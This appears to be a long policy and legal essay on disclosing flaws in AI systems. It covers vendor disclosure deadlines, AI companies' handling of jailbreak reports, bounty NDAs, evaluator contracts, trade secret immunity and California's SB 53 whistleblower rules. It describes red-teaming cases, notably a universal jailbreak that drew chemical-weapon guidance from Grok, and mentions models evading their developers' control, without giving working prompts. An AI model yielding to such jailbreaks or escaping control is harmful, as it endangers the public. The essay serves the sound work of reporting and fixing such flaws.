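Several organisations that report software flaws publish the deadlines they give vendors, and those deadlines are the nearest thing to a norm. CERT/CC gives vendors 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* sets no fixed deadline for vendors that cooperate, but the agency may publish after 45 days if a vendor does not respond or will not agree to a reasonable schedule.

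The other two changed their rules in November 2026. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero would publish every finding a fixed number of days after reporting it, and that this number would fall in stages from 90 to 30. Three days later, Anthropic cut its 90-day window to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Reports made before 1 January 2027 keep the 90-day window. The full terms are in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software.

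| Body | Normal publication date | If the vendor is silent | If attackers are using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the report | Warns companies downstream, sends the vendor a reminder, then publishes | Probably earlier, with no fixed number |
| CISA | Agreed with the vendor | May publish 45 days after the first attempt at contact | May change the schedule, with no fixed number |
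| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Same as the normal date | Follows Google's separate 7-day rule |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | Aims to involve an outside coordinator after 30 days | 7 days |
| Anthropic, reports from 2027 | 30 or 45 days, or when a patch is out, if sooner | Aims to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |

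CERT/CC's steps for a silent vendor come from CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.

Project Zero and Anthropic are moving faster mainly because AI makes it more likely that someone else will soon find the same flaw. Silvanovich adds that attackers can now use a patch to work out the flaw almost immediately, so Project Zero has dropped the extra 30 days it used to give users to install updates. Anthropic still generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

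There are also arguments against shortening deadlines too far or too suddenly. CERT/CC considers 45 days hard enough for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter deadline would help. Vendors warned Project Zero that a sudden cut could make them fix the flaws it reports before more severe ones, or give up on deadlines they could not meet. That is partly why Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages.

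Most of the policies leave room for exceptions. CERT/CC allows more time when a fix requires changes to a technical standard, and Anthropic may give 14 more days to a vendor that is making progress. Project Zero has abolished its 14-day grace period but still expects to make rare exceptions. It made one for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors that it kept private for 216 days. Anthropic has also been more lenient than its rule suggests. In November it acknowledged that it had not published some of its high- and critical-severity findings by the 90-day limit, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days.

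The bodies disagree about whether severity should change the deadline. Anthropic's new policy gives vendors less time for the worst flaws. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage attackers can do with a flaw, but not how likely they are to find it, so Project Zero ignores severity. CERT/CC expects in its policy that especially serious threats will shorten the schedule, but in *Disclosure Timing* it lists severe impact, particularly on safety-critical systems, as a reason to delay disclosure. Separating confidential reports from publication mostly resolves the conflict, because severity, like irreversibility, is a reason to tell an authority sooner and the public later.

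These deadlines all apply to publication, and the organizations that set them often share findings confidentially much earlier. Anthropic will try to bring in a coordinator after 15 days without a reply. Before publication, CERT/CC generally tells anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, sometimes including operators of critical infrastructure at risk. Project Zero, by contrast, normally refuses to share embargoed reports with third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. Those risks are a reason to tell one competent authority rather than several, though they matter less when the developer has stopped working on the problem.

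The deadlines Anthropic sets for other companies do not apply to reports about its own systems. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks finders not to tell the public or any third party about a flaw until they have written notice from the company, and it sets no deadline for that notice. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but a finder who followed the policy literally could wait indefinitely.

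### How AI developers handle incoming reports

The 2025 study by Piao and colleagues is the broadest look at what AI companies promise to do with reports. The researchers took their 264 companies from product lists in nine AI-related categories compiled by the market research firm Gartner. They searched for each company's reporting policy in a database of security contact files, on the main bug bounty platforms and through search engines, and then checked the company's website. This produced 168 policy documents. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in theirs, and the researchers analysed those passages in detail. They then sorted all 264 companies into three groups:

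- **Proactive (46 companies, 17%)** explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports. Another 29 fold AI into their existing rules, and eight, including OpenAI, send AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing.
- **Silent (115 companies, 44%)** accept security reports but do not mention AI.
- **Restrictive (103 companies, 39%)** either have no reporting channel at all (96) or refuse reports about AI (7).

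Even a proactive company may reject reports of jailbreaks, and most policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them. Google's reasons were that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first reason is weak when the user is trying to build a weapon, since the victims will be other people. The second is better, but a developer that cannot prevent every jailbreak may still be able to block the one reported.

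The study measured documents rather than behaviour, so it classes Cursor as silent even though Cursor had already patched at least one AI flaw. Its data end in August 2025. The high share of restrictive companies is also weak evidence about the makers of the most capable models, since only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms.

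One case suggests that having a reporting channel guarantees little, even at a major developer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the company behind the Grok models and now part of SpaceX, about a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. He used the safety address that xAI's bounty programme lists for problems with its models. The email included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to the essay he and Gleave published in August 2026.

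This is Barton-Cooper's own account of a single report, and somebody at xAI may have read it and acted without telling him. But he had sent it to the address the company asked for, and the danger he described was about as serious as any a jailbreak can pose. A finder in this position cannot tell whether the developer has fixed the flaw, rejected the report or never opened it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried the reporting tools inside Google's product. A user can mark an answer as unsafe with a thumbs-down, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot describe the technique that produced it. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers and has had more success through its contacts. Developers listen to FAR.AI, but dispute how severe its findings are and set their own timetable for improving safeguards.

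The two authors suspect that some developers prefer not to know. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company may avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could help somebody sue it for negligence. This incentive is plausible, but it does not show why xAI failed to reply, which could also happen if too few people were checking the inbox.

### Whether deadlines speed up fixes

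The evidence that deadlines work comes from ordinary software. For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, its future researchers let vendors decide when to disclose flaws. Project Zero reports that many fixes then took over six months and some flaws were never fixed. By July 2025, the team counted 2,131 flaws reported under its 90-day deadline. Only 95 had become public before users could get a patch, so Project Zero puts the share fixed in time at 95.5%.

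From February 2015, Project Zero offered vendors 14 days beyond its 90-day deadline if they committed to shipping a fix in that time. Under this policy, 298 flaws were still open on day 90, and vendors fixed 238 of them in the next two weeks, which suggests that many vendors were timing their fixes to the deadline. One vendor's response time also improved by 40% over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

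But Project Zero had no comparison group and chose its own examples. It also acknowledges that some vendors gave its reports priority over reports without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other fixes. In an independent 2010 statistical study, the economists Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found that software vendors release patches sooner once a flaw is public. They measured the effect of publication itself, so their finding supports deadlines only to the extent that vendors act to avoid publication.

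AI developers may not respond to a deadline in the same way. A deadline puts pressure on a vendor because the finder is willing to publish when it passes, but no responsible finder would publish a working method for getting chemical-weapons instructions. For the most dangerous flaws, a deadline is credible only if the finder promises to tell an authority instead.

### What waiting costs

A finder can compare a 45-day wait with a 90-day one by repeating the earlier calculation day by day. If attackers have a constant 0.5% chance of finding the flaw each day, a figure chosen only for illustration, the probability that they have found it is about 20% after 45 days (1 − 0.995⁴⁵) and 36% after 90. The table also shows results for a lower and a higher daily chance.

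| Days without a fix | 0.1% a day | 0.5% a day | 2% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 13.2% |
| 30 | 3.0% | 14.0% | 45.5% |
| 45 | 4.4% | 20.2% | 59.7% |
| 90 | 8.6% | 36.3% | 83.8% |

The daily chance matters more than the choice between 45 and 90 days, and it is a guess. For some jailbreaks it may be high. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. If there are that many, fixing one also removes little of the danger, and an authority may need to know that the safeguards are generally weak more than it needs the details of a particular method.

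The risk of discovery stops growing once the developer fixes the flaw, so the 90-day figure applies only to slow developers. The calculation also does not justify early publication, which could reveal the flaw to attackers immediately. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed software flaws makes little difference. Each flaw is usually only one part of a working attack, and attackers skilled enough to build the rest could find other flaws anyway. That argument applies less well to jailbreaks, because a person may only need to copy the prompt.

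### When to shorten or skip the wait

Active exploitation is the clearest reason to stop waiting. CERT/CC regards an embargo as effectively over once there is evidence that attackers are using the flaw. Google supports publication after seven days without a patch or an advisory, because attackers compromise more devices or accounts each day. Google accepts that seven days may be too short for a fix but considers it long enough to tell users how to protect themselves, for example by disabling a service. Governments can expect users of vulnerable software to act even faster. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that CISA has given US civilian agencies three days to fix, disable or disconnect systems with the most serious flaws. If criminals are already using a jailbreak, the finder should tell an authority and the developer, which can block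 the attack, on the same day.

A developer's refusal to fix a flaw also ends the wait. CERT/CC considers a finder's implied obligation to coordinate with a vendor over once the vendor has reviewed the report and decided to do nothing. Project Zero goes further and publishes the technical details, reasoning that a vendor that won't fix a flaw is treating it as an ordinary bug. This encourages vendors to assess reports carefully, but it is a bad rule for dangerous jailbreaks, which remain dangerous even if the developer dismisses them. After a refusal, the finder is free to approach an authority, but whether to publish still depends on how much harm publication would do.

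If the developer replies that a flaw is "out of scope", it is worth writing once more to explain the danger and ask directly whether the company will act, since CERT/CC advises vendors to fix such flaws anyway if they can.

After about two weeks, silence starts to suggest that a vendor will not reply. The *Disclosure Policy* of RCE Security, a small security firm, gives vendors 14 days to respond because, in 95% of its past cases, those that missed that deadline were unlikely to reply at all. CERT/CC is more patient with a vendor that has replied before. It considers that vendor unresponsive only after repeated contact attempts and at least two weeks of silence, and only if an agreed embargo has expired or six weeks have passed since the last reply. For a grave flaw, two weeks without any human reply seems long enough to justify a confidential report. Publication should normally wait longer,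 and CERT/CC recommends sending the vendor a copy a few days beforehand.

Some researchers have published flaws in AI products after vendors failed to fix them. Piao and colleagues report that Boucher and colleagues found that a single invisible change to a text's encoding could be used to attack various commercial language models. Boucher and colleagues told the companies but got little response, and most of the companies had not fixed the flaw at the time. Mindgard published the Cursor flaw in July 2026, about seven months after its first email. Under CERT/CC's 45-day rule, the wait would have ended on 29 January.

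Barton-Cooper published the fact that xAI had not answered him, but not the method. CERT/CC generally warns against announcing a flaw while withholding the details, because a skilled person who knows which feature to examine can often find it. Project Zero disagrees, and in 2025 it began announcing its reports within a week of making them. The risk depends largely on how specific the announcement is. Attackers already assume that large models have jailbreaks, so learning of one more helps them little, but a hint about how it works might help them a lot.

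A finder who expects retaliation should usually still notify the developer, but may need to do so differently. An outside researcher can report anonymously or ask a coordinator to pass on the finding without naming them. CERT/CC still prefers that the vendor get a chance to fix the flaw, but accepts that the vendor's past treatment of finders may make this infeasible. Anonymity protects insiders less well, because only a few employees may have known about the flaw. An insider who could lose their job for raising the flaw internally has a good reason to go to an authority first, subject to local whistleblower law.

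The hardest case is when notice might lead somebody to destroy evidence. This is rarely a worry if the finder can reproduce the flaw, since they can save dated recordings before writing to the developer. The risk is greater when the evidence consists of internal test results, messages or usage logs that only the developer holds, especially if the report would accuse managers of hiding them. An authority with legal powers may be able to order the company to preserve the records, but only if it acts before the managers know. In such cases, the finder should let the authority decide when to tell the developer. The finder needs a specific reason to expect destruction, such as an instruction to delete a test result. Otherwise, anyone who distrusts the company could use the same argument to skip notice every time.

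## What confidentiality agreements, terms of use and trade secret law forbid

Even after waiting long enough, a finder may still be bound by a promise to keep the flaw confidential. Employment contracts, testing agreements and bounty rules often contain such promises, and a developer can enforce them by suing for damages or asking a court to forbid the disclosure. Unlike a contract, trade secret law also binds people who never agreed to it, and the most serious violations are crimes.

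### Bug bounty agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI pay for universal jailbreaks that defeat their safeguards against biological weapons, and both require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000. Participants may say publicly that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need Anthropic's express consent to disclose jailbreaks "(even resolved ones)", the test questions, details of the classifiers, or anything else related to the programme. Anthropic may share or publish their submissions indefinitely.

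OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty a permanent private programme in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The announcement says only that participants will sign an NDA. In the April version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the NDA covered all prompts, completions, findings and communications.

Anthropic has a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that requires no NDA and pays nothing. AI Frontiers attributes the channel's openness to outside pressure, since Anthropic set it up after the US government intervened over the model.

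| Programme | Publication | Telling other developers | Telling governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | No stated exception to the ban | No stated exception to the ban |
| OpenAI, biology (April wording) | The NDA covers all findings | No stated exception | No stated exception |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Allowed after agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Expressly allowed | No NDA forbids it |

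The signed NDAs may contain exceptions that the public rules leave out, so a participant should check the agreement itself. Anthropic's ordinary security bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, has more generous terms. Anthropic tells researchers there that they are free to report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations and promises that "we will never attempt to restrict such disclosures".

Developers argue for secrecy because a published jailbreak helps attackers until someone fixes the flaw. The test questions also need to stay secret, because a developer can't use them to compare safeguards once everyone has seen them.

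Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave accept in their AI Frontiers essay that disclosing a flaw before it is fixed is a serious risk, but argue that an embargo of a few months, as in software security, would deal with it. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also propose exceptions for telling governments and for telling other developers whose models have the same flaw.

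The critics are right about resolved jailbreaks, since a ban that continues after the fix can't be meant to give the developer time to make it. Their case is weaker when a fix blocks one prompt but close variants still work, because publishing the old prompt might help attackers find a new one. That risk is a reason not to publish the method, but it doesn't justify keeping a government from learning that the safeguard failed, unless the government is likely to leak the details.

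These NDAs bind only people who join a bounty program, not someone who discovers a jailbreak on an ordinary account and never applies. The best time to consider reporting to authorities is therefore before signing, when a finder can still ask for a written exception or decline the money. No general US rule voids bounty NDAs, although the law overrides them for some reports of lawbreaking, as explained below. If a jailbreak is dangerous but involves no lawbreaking, the broad wording appears to forbid a participant from reporting it to an authority, and the participant would have to hope that a court refused to enforce the NDA.

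Anthropic lets participants reveal that they take part, so one of them may be able to get around this restriction by telling a regulator that much and waiting for it to order disclosure of the rest. Many NDAs allow disclosures that the law compels, and a court is unlikely to punish someone for obeying a valid order. This only works if the regulator has the power to issue such an order and is interested enough to use it.

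Developers can also loosen their terms quickly. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives about 50 large companies and infrastructure operators access to Mythos, a model that finds software vulnerabilities. Partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that in May Anthropic began telling partners they could share findings at their own discretion with regulators, industry groups, software maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible-disclosure norms. According to Anthropic, the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared attackers would target them.

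The change came as Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, was objecting to the restrictions. In a letter to Anthropic, he argued that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. In *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), his office presented the new terms as a response to the letter, but Quartz reported that Anthropic had begun telling partners about them the week before he sent it. Most Glasswing findings concern flaws in other companies' software, so Anthropic had less to lose by releasing them than it would with flaws in its own models.

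### Contracts of independent evaluators

Developers who let independent evaluators study unreleased models or internal records usually require confidentiality and the right to review the evaluators' reports before publication.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows such terms unusually clearly. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published assessment. METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to redact information that could speed up other AI developers.

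Anthropic had the right to redact METR's public report on how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The terms were better than an ordinary NDA because readers at least know that evidence is missing and roughly how much it mattered, but they still can't check the conclusions. If the same terms applied to a dangerous flaw, an evaluator could announce that a serious problem exists, but outsiders couldn't judge it. Anthropic's right to redact applied to the public report, and the contract should separately state whether an evaluator may show the full version to a regulator.

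Evaluators have begun to agree on minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, issued the AEF-1 standard in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish a policy on how they disclose vulnerabilities. Under its own policy, Transluce generally publishes a security vulnerability in a publicly available system within 60 days of notifying the developer, and it may warn other developers whose systems could share the flaw. Where an NDA prevents this, Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows.

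The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, goes further for evaluators who work inside AI companies. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It calls for these terms:

- The company limits the scope of NDAs.
- Evaluators can communicate promptly and without filtering with the company's board and "other privileged oversight bodies".
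- Evaluators can publish findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process. The company may redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
- The company does not retaliate over unflattering findings, including through lawsuits, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.

The letter lists METR, Transluce and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1. It is harder to get developers to accept the letter's own terms. METR's agreement with Anthropic, published seven weeks later, let the company redact any non-public information, a broader right than the letter would permit. The letter also does not mention regulators by name. Its phrase "oversight bodies" could include them, but an evaluator relying on that phrase would want the contract to say so.

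Even a perfect contract can't oblige a developer to invite an evaluator back. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 cannot stop the prospect of future access from shaping current evaluations. In its hypothetical example, an evaluator writes a glowing report because he fears that anything less would lose him a job offer and later invitations. Similarly, one METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during the October assessment. METR disclosed this but still answered "No" to the AEF-1 question about simultaneous employment, because the question doesn't cover talks about future work.

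This gives evaluators an incentive to soften findings or keep them from the authorities, though it doesn't prove that any evaluator has done so. The incentive is probably stronger for a report to a regulator than for a critical paragraph in a joint publication. A developer can decline to renew an agreement without breaching it, and evaluators with several clients or other funding can more easily absorb that loss.

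### Employment agreements and OpenAI's exit terms

Employees of AI developers normally sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and it usually lasts beyond their employment. It tends to cover nearly everything non-public that they learn at work, including test results and internal arguments about risk. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company. It can be broader than a confidentiality agreement because it may apply to opinions based entirely on public information.

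In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from criticising the company for life and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Employees who refused risked losing their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. He believed he would lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

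After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so when people refused to sign. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses, except where the promise was mutual. Kokotajlo therefore gave up less than he had expected, but he had to decide while the threat stood. The clause could deter people even if OpenAI never used it. An employee with most of their savings in company shares would think hard before making a confidential call to a regulator that might count as disparagement.

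Refusing to sign an exit agreement doesn't cancel the confidentiality agreement an employee signed on joining. A former employee who refuses can say that the company is reckless, but may not be free to disclose the internal test results that prove it.

### The SEC's rule against gagging witnesses

The clearest US limit on these contracts is Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Adopted in 2011, the rule forbids anyone to impede an individual from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. There is a narrow exception for agreements covering some information from lawyers' work for clients.

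A company can break the rule through wording alone. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form that witnesses signed in internal investigations, although it knew of nobody the form had silenced. The form warned witnesses that they could face discipline for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval.

The rule also protects people other than employees of public companies. In 2023 the SEC penalised Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, for making departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. In 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that let retail clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it themselves. By the same reasoning, the rule should protect a bounty participant or an evaluator's employee.

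In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI. They alleged that its agreements required staff to waive whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

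Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, which seriously limits its use for AI flaws. If a developer tells investors that its safeguards reliably block help with weapons, while its own tests show that they fail, the flaw may be evidence of fraud and the rule applies. If the developer has told investors the truth, the same flaw is probably outside the rule. The rule also does not cover reports to a health department or a security agency, though other statutes protect some employees who make them.

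### Terms of use

Outside researchers have usually accepted only the terms of use that apply to every customer. These bind whoever opened the account. They mostly restrict what users do with the product, and seldom forbid reporting test results to an authority. But AI Frontiers points out that probing a model for harmful outputs itself violates developers' usage policies. A developer can then close the account and in principle sue for breach of contract, although it would have to prove a loss to recover much.

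Some software companies have also tried to restrict what customers say about their products. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, once told customers not to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a state court found the language deceptive and barred the company from using it.

Congress later passed the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids terms in standard, non-negotiable sales contracts that forbid individuals to assess a company's goods, services or conduct. The act would help a customer who reports that a chatbot gives dangerous answers, but it doesn't protect the disclosure of trade secrets and doesn't apply to employment or contractor agreements. It also doesn't protect the testing method, so a researcher still has to consider computer crime law and whether the developer has promised a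 safe harbor.

### Trade secrets

Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. Model weights and unpublished training methods plainly qualify. An internal report of a flaw might too, since a competitor could learn from the failed experiments in it. A flaw that any customer can find by typing a question is much less likely to qualify.

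Trade secret liability also depends on how the finder learned of the flaw. US law does not treat reverse engineering or independent discovery as improper. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 similarly allows people to observe, study and test a product on the public market, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. Outside researchers who report only what they found by testing a public model will therefore rarely have a trade secret problem, but insiders and contracted testers often will.

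For them, Congress created an immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, now in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code. A disclosure to an authority has to pass several tests:

1. **The person reporting is "an individual".** This includes employees, contractors and people with no connection to the company. The text does not extend to organisations, so a nonprofit evaluator that files a report in its own name can't safely assume that the immunity covers it.
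2. **The recipient is a federal, state or local government official, or an attorney.** The disclosure can be indirect, for instance through the finder's lawyer. A journalist, another developer or a private coordinator does not qualify. Nor, on a natural reading, does a foreign regulator such as the EU AI Office.
3. **The individual makes the disclosure in confidence.** Copying in a reporter would forfeit the protection.
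4. **The sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.** The violation can be of any law, and the finder needs to suspect it rather than prove it.

An individual who meets these conditions is not criminally or civilly liable under federal or state trade secret law. A separate provision covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and individual contractors. An employer that fails to do so can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee or contractor in a federal trade secret case.

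The immunity offers uncertain protection in court. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, an employee who had removed company documents and given them to his lawyer. Loftus invoked the immunity, but the federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because it did not yet know which documents he had taken or how he meant to use them. In 2021, however, a court in Ohio applied the immunity and dismissed the energy company FirstEnergy's trade secret claim against Michael Pircio, who had worked for one of its contractors and passed documents to his lawyers for a complaint to the SEC. These cases suggest that a finder should take only what the report needs and keep a record of where it went.

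Section 1833(b) also mentions only trade secret law. It does not expressly bar a developer from suing for breach of an NDA, and it does not excuse unlawful access to the information. A contract claim would face other obstacles, but the finder might have to establish them in court.

Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive requires courts to dismiss a trade secret claim if the defendant disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. The recipient does not have to be an official, and the disclosure does not have to be confidential. Other exceptions in the article protect freedom of expression and any legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises. According to the directive's preamble, courts may also excuse people who had every reason to believe in good faith that they met the conditions.

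The EU exception for trade secrets is broader than the US rule because it covers misconduct that is not illegal. It is also vaguer, and each member state has put it into its own law. Like the US immunity, it protects against trade secret claims but does not by itself cancel a contract.

### Flaws that are dangerous but lawful

An employee might discover that a released model gives experts real help with a chemical weapon. The developer may have investigated honestly, made no false statements and met every legal requirement, but be unable to find a fix and unwilling to withdraw the model. A government might badly want to know, but because the employee suspects no violation of law, neither section 1833(b) nor Rule 21F-17 applies. Under Article 5, the employee would have to persuade a court that keeping the model on sale is misconduct, or else rely on the exception for legitimate interests.

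In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms against people who raise risk-related concerns, and to create an anonymous way to report those concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body.

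New AI laws have narrowed the gap by placing more legal duties on developers. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that ignores its framework may be breaking the law. General bans on deceptive business practices can also apply when a company advertises a safeguard it knows does not work.

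It is therefore worth asking a lawyer whether a dangerous flaw also points to a violation. Section 1833(b) covers that conversation too, if its purpose is to report a violation. The suspicion has to be genuine. A finder who adds an accusation of fraud just to qualify for immunity may fail the "sole purpose" test and could also mislead the authority about what is wrong.

### When courts refuse to enforce secrecy

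If no statute protects a finder, they can argue that enforcing the contract would be against public policy. Under section 178 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, a court should refuse to enforce a term if legislation makes it unenforceable, or if a public policy against enforcement clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. The court weighs what the parties justifiably expected against the strength of the policy, how far refusing enforcement would further it, and how serious and deliberate any misconduct was.

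The argument succeeded for a contracted tester in *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a case about an oil well. The well's owners had hired the surveying company Sperry-Sun to measure the well's direction and had required it to keep the results confidential. The survey showed that the well ran under a neighbour's land, and Sperry-Sun told the neighbour. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the confidentiality agreement because doing so would have helped to conceal a theft of oil.

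Courts are also reluctant to let private agreements stop witnesses from talking to an agency. The drug company Astra USA had settled harassment complaints on terms that forbade employees to help the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US discrimination law. In 1996, a federal appeals court held that Astra could not use those terms to stop people from communicating with the commission.

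A whistleblower who copies too many documents can lose this argument. Mary Cafasso worked for a subsidiary of the defence contractor General Dynamics. She suspected the subsidiary of defrauding the government and copied almost 11 gigabytes of its files. In 2011 another appeals court upheld the company's claim that she had breached her confidentiality agreement. The court did not decide whether a public policy exception might protect whistleblowers in general, but said that anyone relying on one would have to show why they reasonably needed to remove the documents.

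All three disputes involved suspected illegality, so they offer limited support to someone reporting a lawful danger. English judges went further in *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984). Two former employees had leaked documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of a police breath-testing machine. The Court of Appeal let a newspaper use the documents, although nobody had shown wrongdoing by the manufacturer, because a faulty machine could cause innocent drivers to be convicted. An AI flaw that endangers the public without breaking any rule is a close parallel.

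*W v Egdell* (1989) fits a contracted tester's position even better. A man who had killed five people was seeking release from a secure hospital, and his lawyers commissioned a report from the psychiatrist Henry Egdell, who concluded that the man was still dangerous. When the lawyers withdrew the application and kept the report to themselves, Egdell sent it to the hospital, and a copy went to the government. The Court of Appeal held that the danger justified telling the responsible authorities. The trial judge had said that selling the report to a newspaper would have been unlawful.

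A finder can't count on an American court to follow these English decisions, and even in England the outcome depends on the facts. A finder has the best chance with a limited, confidential report about a grave danger, made to a body that can act on it. But a court decides only after the developer has sued, and the finder may run out of money long before the ruling. Getting legal advice before reporting and negotiating an explicit exception into the contract before starting work both cost much less than winning a lawsuit.

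## Legal protection for employees and contractors

An employee who loses her job for talking to a regulator can turn to whistleblower laws, which cover retaliation that defences to a secrecy lawsuit do not. These laws cannot stop a developer from dismissing her, but they let her sue for compensation or reinstatement. Most also override an agreement that forbade the report.

Some of these laws protect only reports of lawbreaking. An insider with evidence of a dangerous but lawful flaw needs one that goes further.

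### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, published in January 2026 by the legal research institute LawAI, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have crossed that threshold, though the list is probably longer now.

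An employee can report a breach of SB 53 itself, or a danger that breaks no law. For the latter, she needs reasonable cause to believe that what the developer is doing creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or in property damage of more than $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

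- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A universal jailbreak for chemical weapons could meet this definition, but many cyber jailbreaks would not, however much damage they might do, because a human attacker directs the model. LawAI also criticises the single-incident rule. If a chatbot encouraged hundreds of vulnerable people to harm themselves in separate conversations over a year, each incident might fall below the threshold. A collapse in a company's share price would not meet the threshold either, since Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2* shows that lost equity value does not count as property damage.

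The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot excuse a jailbreak in its own model by pointing to rival models that share it, although Anthropic's severity scale might allow that excuse.

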